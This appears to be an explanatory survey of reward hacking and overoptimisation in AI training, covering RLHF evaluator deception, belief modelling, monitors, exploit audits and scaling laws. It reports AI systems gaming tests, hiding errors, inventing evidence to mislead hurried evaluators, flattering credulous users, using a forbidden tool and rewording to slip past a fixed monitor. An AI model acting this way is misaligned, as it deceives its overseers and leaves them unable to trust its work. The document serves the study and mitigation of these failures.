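Overjustification is less obvious, because informing the evaluator is usually good. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who has an hour a week with an advisor. The student could summarise last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on what to do next. Spending the full hour on last week's work would give the advisor a more accurate picture but leave no time to plan. Similarly, a robot might photograph every shelf it dusts to get full credit, and so dust fewer shelves.

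Two of the paper's examples show that making evaluators more suspicious can help or hurt. In one, an AI assistant tries to install graphics software on a user's computer and can hide the error messages if it fails. A log that doesn't mention the software could mean that the assistant hid a failure or never tried. If the user tends to assume it never tried, the assistant has an incentive to hide errors, which a more suspicious user would remove. In the other, a successful installation normally leaves no message. If the user suspects that silence means the assistant skipped the job, the assistant has an incentive to produce a long log that the user doesn't want to read.

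In the office example, even a suspicious evaluator would score sweeping above real cleaning. If the evaluator valued every clean-looking floor at 0.5 instead of 1, real cleaning would earn 0.45 and sweeping 0.495. Because the two floors look identical, only a check that distinguishes them can change which policy scores higher.

The theory assumes an idealised evaluator whose choices follow a statistical rule. Lang and colleagues consider this assumption optimistic and expect real problems to be at least as bad. They also assume that the system cannot tell the evaluator what happened, which excludes cases such as a chatbot that falsely reports success. Evaluators go wrong because they have to infer what the policy did from what they can see. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the policy behaved could judge its average value correctly without watching it.

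### Modelling what the evaluator believed

One possible remedy for standard RLHF's errors in interpreting feedback is to account for what the evaluator believed. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulations of software installation, using artificial evaluators whose exact beliefs were available to the training procedure. Standard RLHF failed to find the best policy in all four. The version that accounted for beliefs found it in three, although Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the assistant still hid its errors.

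When an evaluator can't see everything that matters, their feedback may not reveal what they value. Suppose an evaluator sees a clean-looking floor and thinks it is equally likely to be clean or to have dirt hidden under the rug. If they value real cleaning at 1 and hidden dirt at 0, they will rate the floor 0.5. They would give the same rating if they valued real cleaning at 0 and hidden dirt at 1. No number of ratings of such floors can distinguish these two sets of values, even if the training procedure uses a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs.

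Theorem 5.2 in the paper shows that, apart from an added constant, two possible sets of values produce the same feedback whenever the difference between them averages to zero under every belief the evaluator could form from an observation. Lang and colleagues call the differences that feedback cannot reveal the ambiguity. They prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. With ambiguity, the procedure may infer values that lead to very bad behaviour, and in one of their examples, some of the possible results are worse than those of ordinary RLHF.

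Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop this idea into a proposal for more realistic systems. In their motivating case, the robot hand, an evaluator approves a clip because they believe the hand is holding the ball. Training should therefore attribute the approval to holding the ball, not to the hand's actual position in front of the camera. Once the system has learned that the evaluator values a grasp, the reward can depend on what the hand actually did and be withheld when it didn't grasp the ball.

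Lang and Forré suggest doing this for complicated tasks with a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model whose internal representations can describe events. The method would use one description of what happened and another of what the evaluator believes happened. It would learn which features of the believed events predict good ratings, then score the actual events by those features.

In the simplest case, the evaluator understands what they see as well as the model does but doesn't see everything. The method is then ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model learns only from what the evaluator saw. A reward model that also received the exact positions of the hand and ball could learn to reward a gap between them, because evaluators approved clips that had one. If it learns from the video alone, its training data never pairs approval with a gap. Lang and Forré say that it could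 then, in theory, generalise to the full record of events.

The method requires evaluators' beliefs to be varied enough to reveal what they value, a condition that Lang and Forré call completeness. If evaluators never notice security vulnerabilities in code, they never rate anything they believe is vulnerable, so their ratings can't show how much they dislike vulnerabilities. In the office, somebody has to find hidden dirt at least occasionally, or learn of it another way. Belief modelling could then use those discoveries to lower the robot's score when its own records show dirt under a rug, even if nobody lifted the rug.

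The foundation model also has to represent the things evaluators care about and correctly predict what those evaluators believed. The second requirement seems to me more likely to fail in practice.

A model that wrongly represented the evaluator as aware of the hidden dirt would treat a good rating as approval of the dirt. Ordinary RLHF already has this flaw. Lang and Forré have not tested the proposal.

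Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that earlier belief models need someone to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which doesn't work for open-ended tasks. They instead train a second model, a monitor, to read the full record of a system's actions and point out deception. A separate verifier checks each accusation and penalises the system if the evidence supports the accusation. Their conditions for success resemble those for the rug. The expected penalty must exceed the gain from hiding, and the verifier's errors must be small enough that accurate reports still score best.

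In one experiment, small language models answered questions and had access to a forbidden tool that supplied the correct answers. They used it in under 1% of cases before training and over 99% after training on results alone. With the trained monitor, use fell to about zero, and the models answered 38–47% of questions correctly without the tool. A monitor that stayed fixed during training did much worse, because the models found wording that got past it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes more generally how improving an evaluator also changes what the policy learns to do. The trained monitor also depends on a complete record, so it wouldn't help with anything the sensors can't detect, such as what is under a rug.

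### Language models and hurried evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure this problem with real people. It tests whether ordinary training makes a language model better at convincing people without making it correct more often.

One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, so reading one in full in that time would have required about five times the normal reading speed. The other task used programming problems from the APPS benchmark. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests.

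Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model against two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded a program for passing each problem's two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests. They compared people's judgements of 250 questions per task with the known answers.

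| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluator error, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares how convincing the mistakes were.

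On programming, the evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's work, spending slightly longer on it (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. On the reading questions, the trained model was better at inventing evidence and at defending a wrong answer consistently. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models' mistakes misled people far less often.

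In their critique *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published through the ICLR 2026 conference, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the original paper's code for the reading task. The code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer, and the reward models were never given the stories. The model therefore usually had to guess, and the reward models could score its argument only on how good it sounded.

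Chandna and colleagues reran the training against general preferences with a newer model, and gave both that model and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories and hid them from the reward model again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that this incentive has already caused trouble in products trained on users' reactions.

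The original team defended the setup in a reply in the LessWrong version of the critique. They wrote that many developers shorten long inputs to save computing power, and that withholding the story from the reward model simulated people who don't have time to check a long text. They still described the misleading behaviour as unintended, but accepted that intention is a matter of degree.

The reply makes the setup sound more plausible than it was. Even a hurried person can look up a quotation in the story, but the reward model had no way to do so. A model that hasn't seen the relevant passage also can't learn to answer correctly, however well people judge its answers. The reading results still show that people approve more wrong answers after this kind of training, but they give little evidence of how often that would happen when the model and the grader both have the text.

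The programming results are better evidence. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the solutions, which may have encouraged dense programs, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The reward also correlated with the students' verdicts (0.59) almost as closely as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

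## Testing a proxy before training on it

Designers can test a proxy before they train anything against it, using results that already exist. They compare its scores with those of careful evaluators:

1. Collect results from several policies that behave differently. For the office robot, these might include an early version, a slow and careful one, a fast one, and one that somebody has deliberately written to score well without cleaning properly.
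2. Score every result with the proxy. Have careful evaluators score the same results without seeing the proxy scores.
3. Take the results two at a time and count how often the proxy and the evaluators prefer the same one.
4. Repeat the count within each kind of case, such as offices with and without belongings on the floor, and again among the results with the highest proxy scores.
5. Study the disagreements. Then repair the proxy, or reserve careful evaluations for the cases it gets wrong.

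Suppose the proxy gives 1 point for each item cleared, and the office again has 95 pieces of rubbish and 5 belongings. As before, a careful evaluation subtracts 50 points for each belonging in the bin.

| Policy | Proxy score | Careful evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Sort 42 items | 42 | 42 |
| Sort 68 items | 68 | 68 |
| Sort 90 items | 90 | 90 |
| Bin everything | 100 | −155 |

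If the designers test only the first four policies, the proxy agrees with the evaluators on all six pairs. The fifth policy adds four pairs, and the proxy ranks all of them wrongly, so agreement falls to 6 out of 10. One of those four pairs compares the two policies with the highest proxy scores. That comparison matters most, because training pushes the policy towards high proxy scores.

An average over many offices can hide the same fault. Suppose the test covers 40 offices with 100 items each, and only one of them contains any belongings. Binning everything earns 100 in 39 offices and −155 in the other, an average of 93.6. Sorting 90 items earns 90 everywhere. Binning everything therefore ranks higher on average by both the proxy and the evaluators' judgment, and the problem shows up only when the office with belongings is examined separately. If more than about 4% of the offices had belongings,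 sorting would be the better policy on average, and the proxy's average ranking would be wrong too.

Some faults show up without careful evaluation. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers of a coding model looked for identical or very similar solutions that had received different grades. If two solutions are identical, at least one of the grades must be wrong. They also looked into tasks that no attempt had solved, which might be difficult or broken.

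### Behaviour missing from the test

Such a test measures agreement only on the behaviour in the sample, and it weights each behaviour by how often it occurs there. Suppose the robot binned everything in one of 10,000 recorded attempts. That attempt hardly affects the overall agreement, but training on the proxy could make binning everything the robot's normal behaviour.

Other behaviour may not appear in the records. Amodei and colleagues mention a robot that earns rewards for cleaning up messes and starts making messes to have more to clean. As with bleach, the number of messes cleaned is a good proxy only for people who have no such incentive. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) makes this dependence part of its definition of reward hacking, under which a proxy can work within a reference distribution of behaviour and fail outside it.

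*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) shows how much the result of testing a proxy depends on the model trying to exploit it. AI models tried to write code that passed the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving the problem. Rajan counted a passing solution as an exploit if it behaved differently from the correct fix when both were run. Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits for 22.4% of the tasks. On the same tests, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them for 57.8%, averaged over three attempts at the whole set.

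Not every difference is a mistake. On just 21.8% of the tasks, Sonnet 5.5's exploits behaved differently on an input that the task description mentioned. The 49 tasks also came from only two software projects. But the increase from the weaker attacker to the stronger one is large, and a designer who had tried only the weaker one would have underestimated what a stronger policy could find.

Wrong solutions have also passed tests and ended up in real training data. Rajan ran 873 solutions that had passed their tests and become training examples for another model. All were chosen because their code differed from the correct fix. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% of them wrong, and two further AI reviews gave broadly similar answers, though no person checked these judgments.

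Strong optimisation also tends to push a policy towards the proxy's errors, so the strength of the training matters as well as the quality of the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) calculate in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the useful amount of optimisation against a learned reward model grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons in the model's training data.

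### How many inspections a rare error requires

A test can include the right kind of behaviour and still miss an error because it is rare. Suppose the robot wrongly bins 1 item in 1,000. The chance that n random inspections all miss the error is 0.999ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the designers need

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

They must therefore inspect 2,995 items. If it takes five minutes to find out whether anybody wanted an item, that is about 250 hours of work.

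A cheap flag can reduce this a great deal. Suppose a sensor marks every item that contains metal, that these make up 2% of all items, and that they contain 90% of the errors. Out of 100,000 items, the robot wrongly bins 100. The sensor marks 2,000 items, which include 90 of the errors, so the error rate among marked items is 4.5%. The requirement becomes

0.955ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ 65.1.

The designers now need only 66 inspections, or five and a half hours. Because they chose the items selectively, three errors in 66 marked items suggest that the robot wrongly bins about 0.09% of all items this way, rather than 4.5%.

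The other ten errors are among the 98,000 unmarked items. To have the same chance of seeing one, the designers would need to inspect about 29,400 of those items at random. These errors may also be of a different kind from the marked ones. As with the camera that recognised only phones, the designers could fix every error the sensor reveals and still have a robot that throws away notes.

The 90% figure is also an assumption, and inspecting only marked items can't test it, so some inspections should be random. A hundred random inspections would have a 95% chance of catching any error that affects at least 3% of items, whether or not it sets off the sensor, but they would probably miss the notes.

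### Can a proxy be unhackable?

More inspections would help, but a designer might hope for a proxy that is safe to optimise without them. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is possible. Let J_true(π) be the average true reward of a policy π, and J_proxy(π) its average proxy reward. The two rewards are *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

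J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) but J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

If no such pair exists, they are *unhackable*. Switching to a policy with a higher proxy score can then never reduce the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1, but the proxy counts only the attic. This proxy is hackable because cleaning only the attic scores 1 on it, while cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0 despite being worth 2. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, provided that the robot always cleans the same set of rooms, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on this proxy but lower on the true reward.

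A proxy can also include every room but give them the wrong values. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy becomes hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom, together worth 2.5, above the kitchen. Roughly, a proxy of this kind can leave out details and remain unhackable if all of them together matter less than any detail it includes.

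This safety disappears if the robot can behave randomly. For example, the proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom could be used to compare two robots. One cleans the whole house on one visit in six and does nothing on the others. The other cleans the kitchen on every visit.

| Policy | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Whole house, one visit in six | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Kitchen, every visit | 0 | 1 |

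The proxy prefers the robot that does half as much good.

The same construction works in general. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither gives every policy the same score. Then some policy must be best on both, and some policy worst on both. A robot that follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise can match any given policy's true reward at some value of λ, called α, and its proxy reward at some value β. If α and β differ, a robot with λ halfway between them scores higher than the given policy on one reward and lower on the other, so the rewards are hackable. For the kitchen robot, α is 1/3 and β is 0, so the halfway value is one visit in six. For unhackable rewards, α and β must therefore be equal for every policy, so both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

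This short argument assumes the robot can choose a policy at random and stick to it. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for robots that choose each action, possibly at random, based only on the current situation. Over all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is *trivial*, meaning that it gives every policy the same score. Neither case helps the designer, who wanted a simpler measure that still gives some information about cleaning.

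The theorem still matters even though real training never explores every possible policy. Skalse explains in a later summary, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, that it also covers all policies sufficiently close to a given starting policy, and all policies that are approximately optimal. Keeping a trained robot close to its original behaviour may limit the damage, but it does not make the proxy unhackable.

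For a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves unhackability for a set of only two policies, a reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the repaired proxy. A company choosing between five finished robots can check all ten pairs directly with careful evaluations. But Skalse doubts that the general result for finite sets is of much practical use, because it holds for proxies that are almost identical to the true reward.

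The definition is also very strict, since a proxy counts as hackable however small the possible loss, and even if training would never find the policies involved. Skalse and colleagues note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it matters little that its proxy would give no credit for that. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. A designer therefore cannot tell from hackability whether training will go wrong. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and validating it before deployment.

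### Looking for exploits on purpose

Almost every useful proxy has exploits, so a tester needs to know which ones a policy could realistically find. One way is to ask capable models to look for them. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a test in which three models were told to cheat on 1,860 computer tasks without seeing the grading code. They succeeded on 409 of the tasks, or 22%, and often found several exploits for the same task, so fixing one could leave others open. According to Rajan's account of this work, repeated rounds of attack and repair reduced one strong model's success rate at cheating on a benchmark from 69.9% to 12.1%.

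The search itself needs careful evaluation. When Rajan did not show the attacking model any of the correct fix, 31% of its supposed exploits were that fix. AI-written repairs were also unreliable, because 61.9% of the new tests rejected the correct solution. Running each new test on a known good solution is an easy way to catch this mistake. In the office, this would mean checking that a new dirt detector does not report dirt on a clean floor.

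*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) presents a way to search for exploits in a form that people can read. Reinforcement learning stores what a model has learned in billions of numbers, but this method leaves the model unchanged and improves its written instructions. A stronger model reads the first model's answers and their scores, then rewrites the instructions to raise the score. If cheating raises the score, the final instructions are likely to describe how to cheat.

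They tried this on three environments with deliberate flaws:

- In Hinted MMLU, half of the multiple-choice questions come with a hint that points to a wrong answer, and the reward goes to the hinted answer.
- In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users ask about delusional ideas. The model sees notes about each user, and if they show that the user trusts AI uncritically, it earns reward by agreeing.
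- In Word Chain, the model links two words through common phrases and then has to criticise its own answer. The grader reads the criticism, so admitting a weakness can cost reward.

Biddulph and Carroll report the highest-scoring instructions for each of the six types of hint and for the other two environments. With these eight sets of instructions, the model cheated in 92–100% of the cases where it could. With the Word Chain instructions, which told it to call every link valid and never express doubt, the model earned a proxy reward of 0.63 but a true reward of 0.24.

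An AI monitor then read either the instructions or, for models trained with reinforcement learning, the reasoning that the model wrote before answering. Biddulph and Carroll measured its *recall*, the share of actual cheating for which the text clearly described the cheat. Among Word Chain models that cheated often, recall was 0.93 for instructions from a search that explicitly asked for exploits. It was 0.32 when the search did not ask for them, though only one such run cheated often enough to count. Recall was 0.01 for the reasoning of trained models.

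False alarms were rare in two of the environments, but in Hinted MMLU the monitor flagged 30 of the 56 sets of instructions that rarely led to cheating. Most of the flagged sets did tell the model to cheat, but the model didn't reliably obey. Finding such instructions is still useful to someone testing a proxy.

The method has limits as a test before training. Five of the eight best sets of instructions came from searches that could copy a model already trained on the flawed reward, and no such model exists before training. In two of the three environments, no instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning, so training might find exploits that the search misses. The cheats were also simple enough to need no written reasoning, so the trained models' reasoning was an especially poor source of evidence.

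The monitor had also been told which cheat to look for. In a related test, another AI model tried to remove the cheating from the instructions. It reduced cheating in Word Chain from 47% to 25% when given a description of the cheat, but only to 43% when given a general definition of reward hacking, partly because it did not count an instruction to leave out criticism as cheating. In the other two environments, it did about equally well with either. A person who knows the task might do better, since the final instructions are short enough to read in full.

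Designers can also check how well their audit finds exploits. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants known exploits in computer tasks and automatically detects when a model uses one. It is meant to test finished models, but designers could plant exploits the same way and count how many their audit finds.

### Faults that appear once training begins

Even a serious audit before training can miss many problems. *Avalon-M1* (2026) audited its training tasks in advance, but still made 305 fixes across 114 collections of tasks during the run, as increasingly capable models tried to maximise reward. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) used AI agents to search for exploits before training, and kept auditing afterwards because the policy might discover new ones. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts, and the grader gave those attempts no reward. Designers therefore need to keep tracking how well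 the proxy agrees with careful evaluation during training.

Records from training show which exploits a model uses. *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (2026), by the Accio Team, describes an audit of 4,352 complete attempts by agents in the development of Occamy-1.0, a model for long office tasks. Automatic detectors first checked for signs such as a high reward for very little work. Reviewers then read each attempt in the context of its task, and any that seemed suspicious got a second review. Finally, the team checked high-risk cases against the raw record and confirmed only those where it could link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation.

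The team confirmed four cases, about 0.09% of the attempts, all from the same task. It concluded that, for a model of this size, reward hacking came mainly from faulty tasks and grading rather than strategic deception.

Other faults the team found support this view. Some tasks required the model to understand images but gave it no working way to do so, and the graders rewarded plausible made-up answers. Another fault could arise in task selection. An impossible task can appear solvable if the model sometimes gets a reward by bypassing the tool it is supposed to use. A filter that keeps tasks with some successes would keep this one, and training would reinforce the workaround. Someone who tried to complete the task with the intended tool before training would have found the fault.

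The four cases are weaker evidence than they look, partly because they all come from one task and so amount to little more than a single observation. There were at least four, since the team left cases with missing evidence unresolved. A faulty task only gives the model an opportunity to cheat. Whether the model takes it depends on the policy, so we would also need to know how often the model met a similar fault and did the work properly anyway. The audit gives designers good reason to repair their tasks first, but it is little help in predicting what the model would do with a fault that nobody has found.

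## Deciding how far to optimise against a proxy

Some faults in a proxy will remain after any audit, so designers also have to decide how hard to optimise against it. The simplest method is selection, in which the robot makes several attempts and the designers keep the one with the highest proxy score. When a language model writes n answers to a question and a reward model is used to pick one, researchers call it best-of-n sampling. Selection doesn't change the model, but it is enough to show how a proxy that helps at first can later do harm.

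### Selecting for error

Suppose that each attempt's proxy score is its true value plus an independent error, and that both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the attempt with the highest proxy score out of 1,000 then scores about 4.6 but has a true value of only 2.3. The other 2.3 points are error, because an attempt usually needs both high quality and a favourable error to beat 999 others. With a perfect measure, the chosen attempt's true value would average 3.2.

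Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When both distributions are normal with mean 0, the expected true value is the proxy score multiplied by

variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of error).

If the error had a standard deviation of 2, an attempt's true value would average only a fifth of its score. The best-scoring of 1,000 attempts would score about 7.2 and have a true value of about 1.4.

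With this kind of error, the winner still gets better as the designers choose from more attempts, though only part of each gain in score is real. The true value falls only if the errors behave differently.

### Errors with heavy tails

Normally distributed errors are rarely extreme. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of a large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. For example, a dirt sensor that occasionally returns an absurd reading might have an error that exceeds t with probability 1/t², for any t above 1. Among 1,000 attempts, the largest error is then typically about 38, while the largest true value is still about 3.2. The attempt with the highest measured score is nearly always the one with the largest error, and its true value is barely better than average.

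*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) analyses a similar worst case, in which a reward model overrates one rare bad answer. The more answers the language model writes, the more likely it is to include the bad one, so the loss can grow with the square root of the number of answers, up to a ceiling.

A common safeguard is to penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. KL divergence measures how far it has moved. For each output of the trained policy, take the natural logarithm of how many times more likely that output has become, then average over the policy's outputs. The unit is the nat. A policy that always gives an answer which the original gave once in 100 attempts has moved ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. Training then maximises

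average proxy reward − λ × KL divergence,

where a larger λ keeps the policy closer to its original behaviour.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this safeguard can fail completely when errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed. However high a reward and however small a KL divergence one chooses, some policy exceeds that reward while staying below that divergence.

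The faulty sensor shows how this is possible. Under the original policy, errors above 1,000 occur once in a million attempts. Suppose a new policy produces them once in 100 attempts and otherwise behaves as before. These errors add at least 10 points to the average reward, but the KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats. Errors above a million originally occur once in a trillion attempts. If the robot dazzles the sensor so that they occur once in 100,000 attempts, and otherwise cleans the office as before, the average reward also rises by at least 10 points, with a divergence of about 0.00015 nats.

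The outcome is much better if the true value and the error are independent and both light-tailed. As the designers weaken the penalty, the true value then rises without limit, unless it has an upper limit of its own. Light tails without independence don't guarantee this. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which errors affect only ordinary attempts, those with true values between −1 and 1. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but nearly all the highest scores still go to ordinary attempts, so even very strong selection leaves the true value at 1 or less.

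Kwa and colleagues also examined two openly available reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. They searched for strings of text with extreme scores. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would move more than 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points, so it would be a poor way to exploit the proxy. The theorem also shows only that a harmful policy exists, and training might not find it. Capping the reward would rule it out but can introduce a new fault. For example, if a share-trading system's reward is capped, making a huge loss even larger does not reduce the reward any further.

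### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues made the foundational measurements of overoptimisation, the stage at which the proxy score still rises while true performance falls. Measuring true performance with people would have required a very large number of ratings, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They had it compare pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

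Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that the true score, measured from the starting policy's average, closely follows

d(a − b d) for best-of-n sampling, and

d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the proxy and the method. They chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000.

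In best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, the true score peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2 and returns to zero at d = a/b = 4.

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence (nats) | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0 |

Picking the best of 24 million answers would be no better than taking the first one. But few designers would get that far by accident, since each doubling of the number of answers adds only about 0.7 nats of KL divergence. By contrast, in reinforcement learning without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Reinforcement learning also needed far more divergence to reach peak answer quality, so a KL limit that suits one method may be quite wrong for the other.

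Gao and colleagues think a and b reflect different kinds of error. Ordinary noise lowers a, as in the example with 1,000 attempts, but cannot make the curve turn down. They attribute b mostly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers. Larger proxies had a smaller b. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance, whatever their size.

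Kwa and colleagues suggest that the decline occurs because error and true value are not independent, since the reward models they examined seemed light-tailed. Limited resources can produce a similar curve, as in the recommendation system whose total value peaked when all four attributes reached 5.

The widely used KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given distance from its starting point, but not a higher score from the gold model. In effect, this was the same as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. Their experiments also leave out any difference between the gold model's scores and what people want, so they cannot measure the effect of fooling an evaluator.

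Performance can rise and then fall even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which train a language model directly on comparisons. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries. The models least constrained to stay close to their starting point did best after only about a quarter of the training data.

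### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they had no clean formula for how much. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues supplied one. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward among answers, K is the KL budget in nats, and M is the number of comparisons. The remaining quantity, p, is the probability that any given answer is a suitable reply to a given question. It represents how well comparisons carry over from one question to another.

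The proof sets two limits on the gain, the first of which comes from the KL budget. The starting policy chooses answers without regard to their rewards, so its average reward is the overall mean. By a standard inequality from information theory, a policy within K nats of the starting policy can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, for every positive t. This limit is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

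The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest, so the rest are worth the mean on average. Only about 2pM of the compared answers suit a particular question, and the policy can at best choose the highest-valued of these. The highest of m normally distributed values is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. The 1 inside the logarithm accounts for the option of choosing none of the compared answers.

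Aouad and colleagues also show that the gain can come within a constant factor of this bound. Their method compares every pair in a set of about √(2M) answers to rank them fully, then picks the highest-ranked suitable answer that the KL budget allows.

The data limit therefore rises very slowly with the number of comparisons. With p = 0.01, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises it only from 2.87 to 4.17 standard deviations.

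The formula also implies that the budget K should grow in line with log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while a larger one gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy's errors without raising the bound. In the example, the two limits meet at 4.1 nats for 3,000 comparisons and 8.7 nats for 300,000. In best-of-n sampling, this means choosing from about 165 answers in the first case and 16,300 in the second, so with a hundred times more comparisons it is reasonable to sample about a hundred times more answers.

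Designers cannot measure p directly, so the rule is better for adjusting a budget than for setting the first one. If they have found a good budget through careful evaluation, they can add about 0.7 nats each time they double the number of comparisons.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy then chose among n answers to each of 128 new questions, with n as high as 8,192, and the researchers recorded the highest average true gain at any n.

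For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve, based on √log M, explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, one based on √M explained 80.3%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The result is therefore much better evidence that the peak grows slowly with M than that it follows √log M in particular. The evidence for √log M was clearer with the two larger proxies. Growth was also slow when about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's true preference.

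These experiments used best-of-n sampling and a related way of reweighting sampled answers, without training a policy or using human ratings. The researchers found each peak with the gold model, whereas a designer would need careful evaluations to find it.

### More capable agents

The same proxy can also be safe for one agent and harmful for another. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine flawed proxies in simulations of road traffic, a pandemic and blood-sugar control, and in an Atari game. They varied the agents' size by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand. Larger agents often earned more proxy reward but less true reward. In some settings, longer training or more precise control also lowered the true reward.

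In four of the nine cases, the true reward fell suddenly once the agent reached a certain size. In one of these, an agent controlled some of the cars joining a highway from a ramp. The true objective was a short average journey, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller agents merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger agents stopped their cars on the ramp. This kept the more numerous cars on the highway moving fast, but the passengers in the stopped cars were stuck.

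A designer who extrapolated from the smaller agents would have missed this. Pan and colleagues tried to detect such changes automatically by comparing each agent's actions with those of a trusted one. Every detector they tested performed poorly in at least one setting.

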